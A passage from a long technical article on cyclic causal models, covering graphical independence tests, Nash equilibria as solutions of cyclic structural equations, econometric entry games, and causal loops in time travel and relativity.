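To apply B-separation, we first list everything that C determines. We start with C itself. Whenever the list contains all the variables with arrows into a cluster, we add that cluster's variables, and we repeat this until nothing changes. A path through the graph consists of stretches inside clusters, joined by arrows. C blocks it if

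1. arrows enter a stretch from both sides, and C contains no variable in that cluster or downstream of it, or
2. the path starts, ends or leaves a stretch along an arrow at a variable that C determines.

A set of variables C B-separates two other variables if it blocks every path between them. The two variables are then independent given C, provided the exogenous variables are independent and each cluster has a unique solution.

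For the bathtub, B-separation also shows that depth and outflow are independent given pressure. Depth equals pressure divided by gravity, so at a given pressure it depends only on gravity, which is unrelated to the outflow. The cyclic SCM of the bathtub puts depth, pressure and outflow in one loop, so sigma-separation does not imply this independence.

Mooij uses the test to find out what stays the same when conditions change. We add a variable R that records which of two situations a bathtub is in. If a set of variables B-separates outflow from R, then the distribution of outflow given those variables is the same in both situations. For example, tubs that overflow at different heights all have the same distribution of outflow for a given pressure. But if we compare an untouched tub with one that someone has cut down, all the equations form a single cluster, and we can't use the test to identify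 anything that stays the same.

### How the four tests compare

The four-variable graph shows how much each test can find. In the table, "alone" means that we know neither X3 nor X4.

| Test | Main assumptions | When it separates X1 from X2 | What it fails to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-separation | acyclic, linear or discrete model, with the solvability conditions above | alone, and given X3 and X4 | dependence in loops like the product model |
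| sigma-separation | a unique solution for each strongly connected component | alone | extra independencies in linear and discrete loops |
| p-separation | finitely many values, at least one solution, and the rule of Ferradini and colleagues | given X3 and X4 | independence of separate causes of a loop, even if the loop has a unique solution |
| B-separation | a unique solution for each cluster | alone | extra independencies in linear and discrete loops |

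If a set of variables sigma-separates or p-separates two others, it also d-separates them. D-separation therefore finds the most independencies of these three tests and is the best of them when its conditions hold. Sigma-separation is safer for a non-linear loop of continuous variables. If some variables determine others exactly, B-separation can find independencies that all three tests miss, such as the one between outflow and pressure given inflow.

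None of the tests can detect an independence that depends on the particular numbers in the equations. Bongers and colleagues give the model X1 = X2 − E, X2 = 0.5X1 + E. Arrows run in both directions between X1 and X2, and the same noise E affects both. But substituting the second equation into the first gives X1 = 0.5X1, so X1 is always 0 and is independent of X2.

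## Is a Nash equilibrium a solution of cyclic causal equations?

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player in a game, such that no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Each player's choice is then a best response to the others' choices. If we write each best response as a structural equation, the equations form a loop, and their solutions are the Nash equilibria.

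In a game named after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, two firms choose how much to produce, and the total determines the price. Suppose the price is 12 − q1 − q2 and production costs nothing. Firm 1's profit is q1(12 − q1 − q2), which for a given q2 is largest at q1 = (12 − q2)/2. Firm 2 faces the same problem, so the equations are

- q1 = (12 − q2)/2
- q2 = (12 − q1)/2

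The only solution is q1 = q2 = 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

This model is simple, as defined in the second section, so it has exactly one solution under every hard intervention. Under do(q1=6), firm 2 produces 3, the price is 3, and firm 1 earns 18.

Forcing firm 1 to produce 6 raises its profit, even though 4 is its best choice in equilibrium. Equilibrium is defined by comparing firm 1's options while holding firm 2's quantity at 4, whereas the intervention lets firm 2 respond. If firm 2 stayed at 4, producing 6 would lower the price to 2 and firm 1's profit to 12.

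### What does firm 2 know?

The profit of 18 comes from a different game, called a Stackelberg game, in which firm 1 chooses first and firm 2 sees the choice. If firm 2 always produces (12 − q1)/2, firm 1's profit is q1(12 − q1)/2, which is largest at q1 = 6.

In Cournot's game, the firms choose simultaneously, so firm 2 can respond only to its belief about q1. Its equation should therefore be q2 = (12 − b2)/2, where b2 is that belief. At equilibrium the belief is correct, and b2 and q1 are both 4. But if firm 1 secretly raises its output to 6, b2 remains 4, and so does q2. The main objection to treating best responses as structural equations is that they hold at equilibrium but imply, wrongly, that firm 2 reacts to a change it doesn't know about.

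If the managers of both firms know the demand curve, each can solve the two equations to form the belief that the other firm will produce 4. The arrows then run from demand to beliefs and from beliefs to quantities. The quantities are related only through their common cause, demand, so there is no loop between them, even though the managers reason about one.

The arrow from q1 to q2 fits a game in which firm 2 sees firm 1's choice, and the arrow from q2 to q1 fits one in which firm 1 sees firm 2's. In a single round of play, the firms can't both wait to see the other's choice. We can still use do(q1=6, q2=4) to calculate the profit from a change that firm 2 doesn't see, but then we have set firm 2's choice ourselves.

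Firms play both simultaneous and sequential games. In *Identification of Sequential Games*, Yoon (2020) finds that Walmart and Kmart entered a significant share of their markets one after the other, and shows in simulations that assuming the wrong order of moves can bias estimates.

### Letting the firms adjust

One reply to the objection is that the equations describe where the firms end up after repeated adjustment. Suppose each firm responds every week to the other's output from the week before. If firm 1 moves from 4 to 6 and stays there, it earns 12 in the first week. Firm 2 then cuts its output to 3 and firm 1 earns 18 a week, so the prediction for do(q1=6) is correct from the second week onwards. White and Chalak (2009), in *Settable Systems*, cite earlier work by Chen and White on conditions under which players who learn from experience converge to a Nash equilibrium.

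As in the bread market, though, adjustment can go on forever. With three firms and the same demand, each firm's best response is half the difference between 12 and the others' total output, and in equilibrium each produces 3. But if all three start at 0 and each responds to the others' output from the previous week, they all produce 6 the next week, then 0, and continue to alternate between the two.

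The adjustment reading also assumes that the firms are shortsighted. Once firm 1 understands how firm 2 responds, it has a reason to abandon its own equation and stay at 6. If both firms stay at 6, the price falls to zero. This reading therefore suits simple pricing software better than firms that plan ahead.

### Intervening on policies

Another reply is that the loop connects the players' policies, which are rules for choosing an action given what the player can see. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* develops this idea in *structural causal games*. The graph of such a game contains the players' actions and payoffs, which form no loop. A *mechanised* version adds a variable for each policy and each other mechanism, such as the demand curve. Arrows between policies can form loops because each player's best policy depends on the others' policies.

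A *rationality relation* lists the policies that a player might adopt, given the other policies and the mechanisms. It replaces the usual structural equation because a player may have several equally good policies. If the relations require best responses and each player makes one decision, the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria.

There are now two ways to make firm 1 produce 6. A *post-policy* intervention changes firm 1's action after both firms have settled on their policies. A *pre-policy* intervention changes firm 1's policy, and firm 2 knows this when it chooses its own.

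| Intervention | q1 | q2 | Price | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Post-policy: firm 1 secretly produces 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Pre-policy: firm 1 commits itself to 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

The difference depends on what the players know, regardless of the order of events. If firm 1 produces 6 in January and firm 2 hasn't heard about it by March, the change is still hidden. But if firm 1 signs a binding public contract in January to produce 6 in June, firm 2 can respond in March, before firm 1 has produced anything.

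A Nash equilibrium is a solution of cyclic causal equations if the equations describe how players choose policies. If they describe actions instead, they correctly predict the effects of a change only when the other players learn about it in time to respond.

The same distinction applies to changes in the market. Suppose demand rises, so that the price becomes 15 − q1 − q2. If both firms know, each produces 5 and earns 25. If neither knows, each still produces 4 and earns 28, which is more than if both knew. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to interventions that only some players can see. If firm 1 alone knows about the higher demand, and knows that firm 2 doesn't, it produces 5.5 and earns 30.25, while firm 2 earns 22.

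When a game has several equilibria, the answer to a causal question is a set. The main example in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* is a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and who decides whether to go to university. The only information a firm's hiring system has about the worker is whether they went. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. There are equilibria in which nobody goes to university, in which everybody goes, and in which half of the hard workers go.

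Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university. If the firm knows about the lottery, a degree carries no information about the worker, so the firm does best to hire everyone. The worker's average payoff is then 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. If the firm doesn't know, it keeps whatever hiring rule it had, and the average payoff can be anywhere from 1.75 to 4.25 across the three kinds of equilibrium. Observing this policy also differs from imposing it. The question "what if we impose it?" has exactly one answer, but "what if we observe it?" has none, because no equilibrium includes a worker who chooses at random in this way.

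Policies can also contain threats. In the Stackelberg game, suppose firm 2's policy is to produce 4 if firm 1 produces 4, and otherwise to produce enough to drive the price to zero. Firm 1's best response is then to produce 4. Firm 2 never has to carry out the threat, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A stricter rationality relation, called subgame perfection, requires a policy to be a best response even in situations that don't arise. It rules out the threat and leaves only the solution in which firm 1 produces 6 and firm 2 produces 3. To write down the causal model, we therefore need to know how the players reason as well as their payoffs.

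### Separating settings from responses

White and Chalak had proposed a different framework, called *settable systems*. Each variable has a *setting*, a value that someone imposes on it, and a *response*, the value it takes when it is free to respond. The modeller also chooses a *partition*, which divides the variables into groups that respond jointly.

If each firm is in its own group, firm 2 responds to q1 = 4 with q2 = 4 and to q1 = 6 with q2 = 3. The two firms' response equations need not hold simultaneously. If both firms are in one group, their joint response is the Nash equilibrium, which depends only on demand and costs. So q1 affects q2 under the first partition but not under the second. Drawing the two separate responses in one graph produces a loop, which White and Chalak regard as an artefact of combining them.

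This captures the difference between responding to a known quantity and working out the equilibrium. But a setting doesn't specify whether the other firm knows about it, so to represent firm 1's secret increase, we again have to set firm 2's quantity to 4 by hand.

White and Chalak argue that they need a new framework because Pearl's definition requires a unique solution and Halpern's more general models can't support causal claims about the endogenous variables. The second point is too strong, since we can still report what happens in all solutions or in some of them. Settable systems get a single answer by adding a rule that selects one equilibrium, such as the one that gives both players a higher payoff, but this helps only if we know which rule the players follow.

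### Why randomising guarantees a solution

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, player 2 wins a penny from player 1, and otherwise player 1 wins one from player 2. So player 2 wants to copy player 1, and player 1 wants to do the opposite of player 2. This gives the same equations as for Ann and Bob when one follows and the other avoids, so the equations have no solution.

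The equations do have a solution if the players can randomise, which game theorists call using a *mixed strategy*. Let p be the probability that player 1 shows heads and r the probability that player 2 does. Player 1 should always show heads if r is below 1/2 and always tails if r is above 1/2. At r = 1/2, every p is equally good. Player 2 should always show heads if p is above 1/2 and always tails if p is below 1/2. At p = 1/2, every r is equally good. The only solution is p = r = 1/2.

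Plotting the best responses in a square, with p on the horizontal axis and r on the vertical axis, shows why they must meet. Player 1's best responses form an unbroken line from the bottom edge to the top, which crosses the square horizontally at r = 1/2. Player 2's form an unbroken line from the left edge to the right, so the two lines must cross. If the players cannot randomise, the middle stretch of each line is missing, and the remaining pieces need not meet.

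John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise. His proof uses a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani about closed, bounded shapes that contain the straight line between any two of their points. Each point in such a shape is assigned a non-empty set of points in the shape. If each assigned set also contains the straight lines between its points, and the sets have no gaps where they change, just as player 1's line has none at r = 1/2, then at least one point belongs to the set assigned to it.

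In a game, each point lists the probabilities that all players use, and its assigned set contains every combination of the players' best responses to those probabilities. If two mixed strategies are both best responses for a player, so is any mixture of them, so each set contains the line segment between any two of its points. Small changes in the probabilities change average payoffs only slightly, so a limit of best responses is a best response to the limiting probabilities. A point that belongs to its own assigned set is a Nash equilibrium.

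A solution is still guaranteed to exist after a pre-policy intervention. If we fix one player's strategy, the others still play a finite game, so Nash's theorem applies to them too. However, there may be many solutions. If we commit player 1 to p = 0.6, player 2 always shows heads, and player 1 loses 0.2 pennies per round on average. But if we commit player 1 to p = 1/2, any r is a best response. Fixing p at the value it already had turns one solution into infinitely many, as happened with the three-variable model in the second section.

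In a mixed equilibrium, changing one player's payoffs can, surprisingly, change only the other player's behaviour. Suppose a sponsor pays player 1 two extra pennies for winning with heads. The payment directly affects only player 1's reasoning, but in the new equilibrium player 1 still shows heads half the time, while player 2 shows heads two-thirds of the time. Player 1's probability can't change because player 2 is willing to randomise only if p = 1/2. Player 2's probability of showing heads has to rise until heads is no longer the better choice for player 1.

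### Two firms and one small market

Economists often need to predict which firms will enter a market. *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) reviews models in which a firm's profit depends on observable factors such as population, on whether its rival enters, and on noise that the firms know but economists don't. A firm enters if its profit would be positive.

Suppose that competition lowers profits. We can call a firm weak if it would lose money even on its own, middling if it would make money only on its own, and strong if it would make money either way. Without randomising, the equilibria are:

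| | Firm 2 weak | Firm 2 middling | Firm 2 strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 weak | neither enters | firm 2 enters | firm 2 enters |
| Firm 1 middling | firm 1 enters | firm 1 or firm 2 enters | firm 2 enters |
| Firm 1 strong | firm 1 enters | firm 1 enters | both enter |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, firm 1 is the only entrant in somewhere between 3/9 and 4/9 of markets. (Two middling firms also have a mixed equilibrium, but many economists leave such equilibria out.)

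Both equilibria have the same number of entrants, so some economists predict only that number. Others assume that one firm moves first, so that firm enters when both are middling.

This doesn't work when each firm gains from the other's entry. De Paula describes an example by the economist Boyan Jovanovic, in which a firm's profit from entering is a noise term, uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, plus a benefit Δ if the other firm also enters. It is always an equilibrium for both firms to stay out. It is also an equilibrium for both to enter if both noise values are above −Δ, which has probability Δ². So if both firms enter in 16 percent of markets, Δ could be anything from 0.4 to 1, depending on how often firms enter when both equilibria are available.

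### Coherent and complete models

Econometricians encountered these problems before anyone connected them to causal graphs. Heckman (1978), in *Dummy Endogenous Variables in a Simultaneous Equation System*, studied simultaneous equations that mix continuous and binary variables. Monfort, Gourieroux and Laffont (1980), in *Coherency Conditions in Simultaneous Linear Equation Models with Endogenous Switching Regimes*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions, which they called *coherency conditions*, for piecewise linear equations to have exactly one solution for every value of the noise.

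A cyclic model with a single kink can have two solutions or none. Suppose Y = X + V, while X = bY + U if Y is positive and X = U otherwise. If b is less than 1, there is always exactly one solution. If b is 2, there are two solutions when U + V = −1, namely Y = −1 and Y = 1, and none when U + V = 1.

Coherency is a severe requirement for entry games. Chesher and Rosen (2020), in *Econometric Modeling of Interdependent Discrete Choice with Applications to Market Structure*, show that the outcome is always unique if at least one firm's profit doesn't depend on whether the other enters. If each firm's entry affects the other's profit and the noise can take any value, some noise values lead to two solutions or none. Requiring a unique solution therefore removes the loop and the strategic interaction that economists wanted to study. Cournot's equations avoid this problem because quantities can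 vary continuously.

*Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) distinguished the two failures. A model is *incoherent* if it has no solution for some values of the noise, and *incomplete* if it has several solutions for some values. Earlier papers often used "incoherent" for both. An entry game is incomplete if each firm loses from the other's entry, or if each gains from it. It is incoherent if one firm wants to enter the markets its rival enters and the rival wants to avoid it, as in matching pennies.

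Tamer showed that an incomplete model can still contain enough information to estimate the firms' payoffs. Useful evidence can come from markets where observable conditions make one firm almost certain to enter. The other firm then faces an ordinary decision about whether to enter against a known rival, and its choices show how much competition reduces its profit. These markets serve the same purpose as an intervention that fixes one firm's action and breaks the loop.

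Weaker assumptions usually give less precise answers. Chesher and Rosen reanalysed two earlier studies, one of motels at 492 rural highway exits and one of airlines on 7,882 American routes. They dropped the motel study's assumption about which equilibrium occurs and the airline study's assumption about how the noise is distributed. The ranges of plausible estimates became much wider, but the data still showed whether firms gained or lost from each other's presence.

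Adding a selection rule would narrow the predictions, but the rule may change when someone intervenes. Suppose a subsidy turns firm 2 from weak to middling in a town where firm 1 is middling. Firm 1 was the only possible entrant before the subsidy, but now either firm could be the one that enters. De Paula quotes the game theorist Roger Myerson's observation that anything that draws players' attention to one equilibrium can make them all expect it, and so bring it about. Publicity for the subsidy could lead both firms to expect firm 2 to enter, even if firm 1 had been the entrant in every earlier case where either could enter.

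## Could events in the world cause themselves in a circle?

A cyclic model can usefully summarize a world in which nothing causes itself. In the bread market, Monday's price affects Monday's sales, which affect Tuesday's price. The loop appears only because the model uses a single variable for every day's price.

For an event to be one of its own causes, some causes would have to come after their effects, as in stories about time travel. Vilasini and Colbeck (2021), in *A general framework for cyclic and fine-tuned causal models*, note that the same cyclic model can describe ordinary feedback or a loop in time, depending on where we place its variables in space and time. In a loop in time, each event happens once instead of repeating until the system settles, and the same set of events has to satisfy all the equations.

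Physicists take the idea seriously because general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, doesn't obviously forbid it. Baumeler and Tselentis (2020), in *Equivalence of Grandfather and Information Antinomy Under Intervention*, recount that Einstein had doubts about this, and that the logician Kurt Gödel later found solutions to the theory's equations that allow travel into one's own past.

### Can a time traveller kill his grandfather?

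The best-known objection is that a time traveller could prevent his own birth. Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, tells the story of Tim, who hates his grandfather. Grandfather died in bed in 1957, but Tim builds a time machine, travels back, and in 1921 lies in wait with a rifle. The argument against time travel is then:

1. Tim can kill Grandfather, because he has a good rifle, plenty of practice and a clear shot.
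2. Tim can't kill Grandfather, because Grandfather lived until 1957 and nobody can change the past.
3. Nobody both can and can't do the same thing, so Tim's journey is impossible.

Lewis accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, because "can" changes its meaning between them. Saying that something can happen means that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which ones. Unlike an ape, Lewis can speak Finnish in the sense that he has the right kind of larynx, but he can't if we also count the fact that he never learned. Similarly, killing Grandfather is compatible with the facts about Tim's rifle and skill, but not with the fact that Grandfather survived.

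The same is true of Tom, an ordinary sniper down the street who shoots at Grandfather's business partner and misses. Tom's success is incompatible with the fact that the partner lived until 1934, but nobody concludes that Tom was unable to kill him. Tim, like Tom, fails for some commonplace reason, such as a distracting noise.

We can write the story as a causal model. Let T be 1 if Tim is born and fires at Grandfather, K be 1 if Grandfather dies in 1921, and L be 1 if the shot is on target:

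- K = T × L
- T = 1 − K

If L is 0, the only solution is that Tim fires and misses. If L is 1, there is no solution. So Lewis's story is consistent only when L is 0, even though the value of L was supposed to come from outside the model. Even if Tim hits the target with 99 of 100 practice shots, he must miss this time, and so must every other traveller who attempts the same thing.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Hanley (2004) argues in *No end in sight* that coincidence is the only possibly objectionable feature that all causal loops share, and that some loops need very little of it. In *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument*, Ismael rejects the common view that self-defeating plans would produce inexplicable correlations that count against time travel. Wasserman (2026) reports in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel: 50 Years Later* that the debate over Lewis's solution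 continues. Each miss can have an ordinary cause, so the misses break no law. But we can't keep treating L as independent noise with its usual probabilities, just as we couldn't treat Bob's job that way in the third section.

### Mellor's argument from chances

The philosopher Hugh Mellor argued in *Real Time II* (1998) that causal loops are impossible even if nobody tries to change the past. Dowe (2001), in *Causal Loops and the Independence of Causal Facts*, sets out the argument. Suppose that an event P causes an event Q, and Q causes P. Mellor assumes that:

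1. An effect has a higher chance of happening with its cause than without it.
2. Causal facts are independent of each other, so the chances that P gives Q don't restrict the chances that Q gives P.
3. In a large sample, frequencies match chances. If P gives Q a chance of 0.6, then Q happens in about 60 percent of the cases with P.

Suppose the chance of Q is 0.6 with P and 0.2 without it, while the chance of P is 0.5 with Q and 0.25 without it. Mellor imagines 20 million cases, half of them with P. Q then happens in 6 + 2 = 8 million cases. Given that number, P should happen in 4 + 3 = 7 million cases, but we started with 10 million.

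The philosopher Joseph Berkovitz found that the contradiction depends on the starting number. If P happens in 10 million cases out of 30 million, then Q happens in 6 + 4 = 10 million, and P in 5 + 5 = 10 million, as it should. Dowe, who credits Berkovitz with the result, gives a proof that any four chances fix a single frequency that works. (There is one exception. If each event happens exactly when the other does, any frequency works.)

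Dowe concludes that Mellor needs a further premise, that we can choose how often P happens whatever the chances are. That premise is reasonable for an ordinary cause, since we can change how many people smoke without changing the chance that a smoker gets cancer. But in a loop, P is also an effect. Dowe imagines a photon that comes out of a wormhole, is absorbed by an atom, and leaves the atom again to enter the wormhole at a later time. Nobody can control the supply of such photons. Pruss (2013) also finds it interesting that the chances in a circle fix all the probabilities, but asks where the absurdity is.

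However, Dowe's solution only makes the totals agree. Of the 10 million cases with P, 60 percent should include Q, which is 6 million. Of the 10 million cases with Q, 50 percent should include P, which is 5 million. These are the same cases, those with both P and Q, so the two numbers should be equal. No frequencies satisfy Mellor's third assumption with these four chances, so the contradiction doesn't depend on how often P happens.

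A better reply is to reject the third assumption, which Berkovitz also challenged. This assumption equates the chance that P gives Q with the frequency of Q among cases where P happens to occur, which confuses intervening with observing. In a loop, P often happens because Q did, so the cases with P include too many in which Q would have happened anyway.

A causal model with independent noise shows how this works:

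- Q happens regardless of P in 20 percent of cases, happens exactly if P does in 40 percent, and never happens in the other 40 percent.
- P happens regardless of Q in 25 percent of cases, happens exactly if Q does in 25 percent, and never happens in the other 50 percent.

Q happens in 60 percent of cases if someone brings P about, and in 20 percent if someone prevents P. Interventions on Q likewise give Mellor's chances for P. Without an intervention, 10 percent of cases have two solutions, one where both events happen and one where neither does, because each event happens if and only if the other does. P therefore happens in 30 to 40 percent of all cases. Q happens in 67 to 75 percent of the cases where P does, rather than in the 60 percent that results from bringing P about. The four chances are consistent with these frequencies, so Mellor's argument doesn't show that loops are impossible.

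### Does the loop as a whole need a cause?

In another of Lewis's stories, a time traveller meets his younger self and tells him how to build a time machine. The younger man remembers the instructions, builds the machine, and goes back to pass them on. Each event has a cause, but it is unclear where the instructions came from.

Lewis agrees that nothing explains the loop as a whole but denies that this makes it impossible. An uncaused loop would be impossible if everything needed a cause, but most people already accept that something is uncaused and inexplicable, whether it is God, the Big Bang or the decay of a tritium atom.

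The comparison with tritium is weaker than it looks. Nothing explains why an atom decays today rather than tomorrow, but physics gives the probability that it will, whereas the model X = Y, Y = X gives no probability for either of its solutions. Baumeler and Tselentis make this complaint about a story in which someone finds a book by the bed containing the proof of a famous theorem, and later takes the book back in time and leaves it there. The book could equally have been in another language or have proved another theorem, so a theory that allows such loops can't predict its contents, even probabilistically.

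The objection that events would cause themselves in a circle applies to loops whose equations have several solutions. If the equations have only one solution, they determine what happens, although no event in the loop comes first.

### No solution, or too many

Physicists reduce both stories to a single bit, X, that travels back in time and becomes its own input. In the grandfather paradox, something flips the bit on the way, so X = 1 − X, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. In the story of the book, the bit comes back unchanged, so X = X, which both values satisfy.

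One response is that a loop limits which states are possible. *Reconsidering Relativistic Causality* (2007) says that any initial state must evolve around the loop back to itself. The physicist Igor Novikov's self-consistency principle is similar, but it also requires the local laws of physics to be the same with or without a loop. Without this requirement, one could remove any contradiction by changing the laws.

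In 1991, Fernando Echeverria, Gunnar Klinkhammer and Kip Thorne applied this idea to billiard balls. Suppose a ball rolls into a wormhole, comes out earlier, and knocks its younger self off course so that it never enters. This is a version of the grandfather paradox. But there can be a consistent history, in which the older ball comes out at a slightly different angle and gives the younger one only a glancing blow. The blow deflects the younger ball just enough to produce that different angle. Baumeler and Tselentis report that physicists who studied such collisions always found a consistent history, and infinitely many for some starting conditions.

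A ball has an advantage over a bit because it can be deflected by any amount. Similarly, matching pennies in the previous section has no equilibrium until the players can choose probabilities between 0 and 1.

David Deutsch used probabilities in a similar way in 1991. His rule is for quantum systems, but we can apply it to an ordinary bit. The rule requires the probability p that the bit is 1 to return unchanged, but not the bit itself. If something reverses the bit, then p = 1 − p, so p = 1/2. If the bit comes back unchanged, any p is consistent, and Deutsch's model takes an even mixture of the solutions, which again gives 1/2.

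The rival rule is post-selection, from the third section. It gives no answer for a bit that is always reversed, because the bit that returns never matches the one that left. The two rules also differ if the device that reverses the bit fails 1 percent of the time and then leaves the bit alone:

| What happens to the bit | Deutsch's rule | Post-selection |
|---|---|---|
| Always unchanged | p = 1/2 | p = 1/2 |
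| Always reversed | p = 1/2 | no answer |
| Reversed 99 percent of the time | p = 1/2, and the device fails 1 percent of the time | p = 1/2, and the device always fails |

Under post-selection, the device behaves like Tim's rifle, which has to miss. Deutsch's rule doesn't change how the device behaves, but in most runs the bit that returns differs from the one that left. This makes sense if there are parallel histories and the bit moves from one to another. Lewis considers a similar story in which Tim kills Grandfather in one branch of time and is born in another. The story is consistent, but Tim doesn't change the past, because both branches exist all along.

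### Exactly one solution, whatever anyone does

Deutsch's rule and post-selection are both ways to handle loops with missing or extra solutions. Ämin Baumeler and Stefan Wolf looked for loops that never have this problem. In their framework, each of several people receives a value from the environment once, does whatever they like with it, and sends a value back. The environment sets what each person receives based on what everyone sends. Baumeler and Wolf (2015) prove in *Device-independent test of causal order and relations to fixed-points* that a deterministic environment is logically consistent if and only if there is exactly one solution for every choice of what the people do.

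With one person, the only consistent environment sends a constant. If the value received depended on the value sent, the person could respond in a way that causes a contradiction. *The space of logically consistent classical processes without causal order* (Baumeler and Wolf, 2015) shows for bits that, with two people, at least one must receive a constant. That person can go first, so there is no loop.

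Three people can form a real loop. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carl send the bits a, b and c. The environment then gives each of them a bit as follows:

- Ann receives 1 exactly if b = 0 and c = 1.
- Bob receives 1 exactly if c = 0 and a = 1.
- Carl receives 1 exactly if a = 0 and b = 1.

If everyone passes on the bit they receive, these are the same equations as for Halpern's three party guests in the fourth section.

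Each person can do one of four things with a bit: pass it on, reverse it, always send 0 or always send 1. That makes 64 combinations. Here are a few:

| Ann | Bob | Carl | Bits received by Ann, Bob and Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes on | passes on | passes on | 0, 0, 0 |
| reverses | reverses | reverses | 0, 0, 0 |
| passes on | passes on | reverses | 1, 0, 0 |
| always sends 1 | passes on | passes on | 0, 1, 0 |

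We can check all 64 at once by looking at what Ann sends. If she sends 0, Bob receives 0 whatever Carl does, and Carl receives whatever Bob sends. If she sends 1, Carl receives 0 whatever Bob does, and Bob receives the opposite of what Carl sends. So Ann's bit decides which of the other two goes first. In both cases, Ann receives 1 exactly when Bob would respond to a 0 with 0 and Carl would respond to a 0 with 1. The bit she receives therefore doesn't depend on the bit she sends, so it is fixed, and it determines what she sends and everything else.

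Ann can influence Bob and Carl, and they can influence her, but she can't send a message to her own past. Baumeler and Tselentis prove that no one can do so in any consistent environment. They also prove that people can create one paradox, where there is no solution, if and only if they can create the other, where there are several solutions.

For bits, simple counting gives a large part of this result. Suppose everyone except Ann has decided what to do. Let N(…) be the number of solutions for each thing Ann might do. Then

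N(passes on) + N(reverses) = N(always 0) + N(always 1),

because each side counts every combination of a bit received and a bit sent once. With a single person, both terms on the right are 1. If passing the bit on gives two solutions, reversing it must give none. The self-supporting book is therefore not as harmless as Lewis's story makes it seem. If its owner can copy out a different proof before returning it, the loop can become contradictory. Lewis could reply that the owner would somehow fail, as Tim does. Baumeler and Tselentis rule this out by assuming that every local action is possible.

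The same equation shows that, for bits without noise, every simple model is also consistent in Baumeler and Wolf's sense. Simple models, described in the second section, have exactly one solution after every hard intervention. Always sending 0 or always sending 1 is a hard intervention, and passing the bit on is no intervention, so each of these three cases has one solution. Reversing the bit therefore gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 solution.

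This is no longer true when variables have three possible values. In another of Halpern's models from the fourth section, three variables are arranged in a circle, and each is 2 if the next one is 1, and 0 otherwise. The model has exactly one solution after every hard intervention, so people who send fixed values can't create a second one. But if three people receive these values, and each sends 1 on receiving a 2 and 0 on receiving a 0, there are two solutions, because they can all send 0 or all send 1.

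Baumeler and Wolf also describe a game that distinguishes their loop from any fixed order. Ann, Bob and Carl each get a random bit. If most of the bits are 0, each person has to guess a particular neighbour's bit. If most are 1, each has to guess the reverse of the other neighbour's bit. In any fixed order, someone has to guess before hearing from anyone else, so the team wins at most 3/4 of the time. With the loop, each person sends their random bit and guesses the bit they receive, and the team always wins.

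Some loops, like a model in the third section, have one solution only on average. Suppose the environment passes bits from Ann to Bob to Carl and back to Ann, and a fair coin decides whether it leaves all three bits unchanged or reverses them all. The average number of solutions is one whatever the three people do, but only if the coin is exactly fair. Baumeler and Wolf consider such loops less physical for this reason. The loop with the three equations needs no coin and disproves the claim that circular causation must lead to contradictions if people are free to act. *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent* (2025) describes the unique solution as a "time-policing" principle that is compatible with free choice.

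### Loops without faster-than-light messages

A consistent loop might still conflict with physics. According to special relativity, no signal travels faster than light, and it is natural to assume that this rules out loops. Vilasini and Colbeck (2022), in *Impossibility of superluminal signalling in Minkowski space-time does not rule out causal loops*, give a counterexample with three bits and a fair coin U:

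- A = U
- C = B if U = 0, and the reverse of B if U = 1
- B = 0 if A and C are equal, and 1 if they differ

B affects C, and A and C together affect B. Both values of B are consistent with either value of U, so Vilasini and Colbeck use post-selection to get probabilities, which makes each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1.

If someone sets B, A and C each still look random. People can detect the choice only by comparing A and C to see whether they are equal. Setting A alone doesn't change the probabilities for B either, because C hides the effect. So experimenters can discover the loop by setting B in one experiment and both A and C in another, but nobody can use it to send a message from one bit to another.

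The loop also has to fit into space and time. Suppose space has only one dimension, and B is at the first point where light from A and light from C can meet. Nobody can compare A with C before that point, so setting B sends no message faster than light. But if we move B or C even slightly, or bias the coin at all, the loop allows signals faster than light.

This loop would fail Baumeler and Wolf's test. Suppose Bob reads the value that A and C give to B and sends the opposite value to C. Under the equations, the value he reads always equals the value he sends, so there is no solution. Vilasini and Colbeck consider only interventions that set a bit to a fixed value, which excludes Bob's.

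Papers also disagree about whether faster-than-light signals would create causal loops. *The standard no-signalling constraints in Bell scenarios are neither sufficient nor necessary* (2023) points out that they wouldn't if they worked only in one special frame of reference. *The operational no-signalling constraints and their implications* (2025) assumes that if information can travel between two events in one frame, it can do so in every frame. It concludes that, under this assumption, banning faster-than-light signals excludes loops, but this refers only to loops that lead to contradictions.

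Grothus and Vilasini (2026) settle a question that the 2022 paper left open for a world like ours. In *Impossibility of superluminal signalling rules out causal loops in conical spacetimes*, they prove that with two or more dimensions of space, the ban on faster-than-light signals rules out every loop that experimenters could detect from the effects of interventions, unless some of its events happen at the same place and time. On a line, light from two events first meets at a single point, and everything both events can reach is in that point's future. In a plane, the light spreads in two circles that meet along a curve, and no point on the curve is earliest for all observers, so there is nowhere to put B.

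The theorem holds whether the underlying physics is classical, quantum or something else. But it assumes that d-separation correctly identifies independencies, which isn't always true in models with loops (see the seventh section). Grothus and Vilasini don't know whether the theorem extends to sigma-separation or p-separation. It also assumes that spacetime itself contains no loops, so it doesn't apply to Gödel's solutions. Grothus and Vilasini leave open whether loops related to Baumeler and Wolf's could fit into an ordinary spacetime.

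## What does an intervention do to programs that call each other?

Programmers often define two functions in terms of each other. Here are three such pairs, with names to tell them apart:

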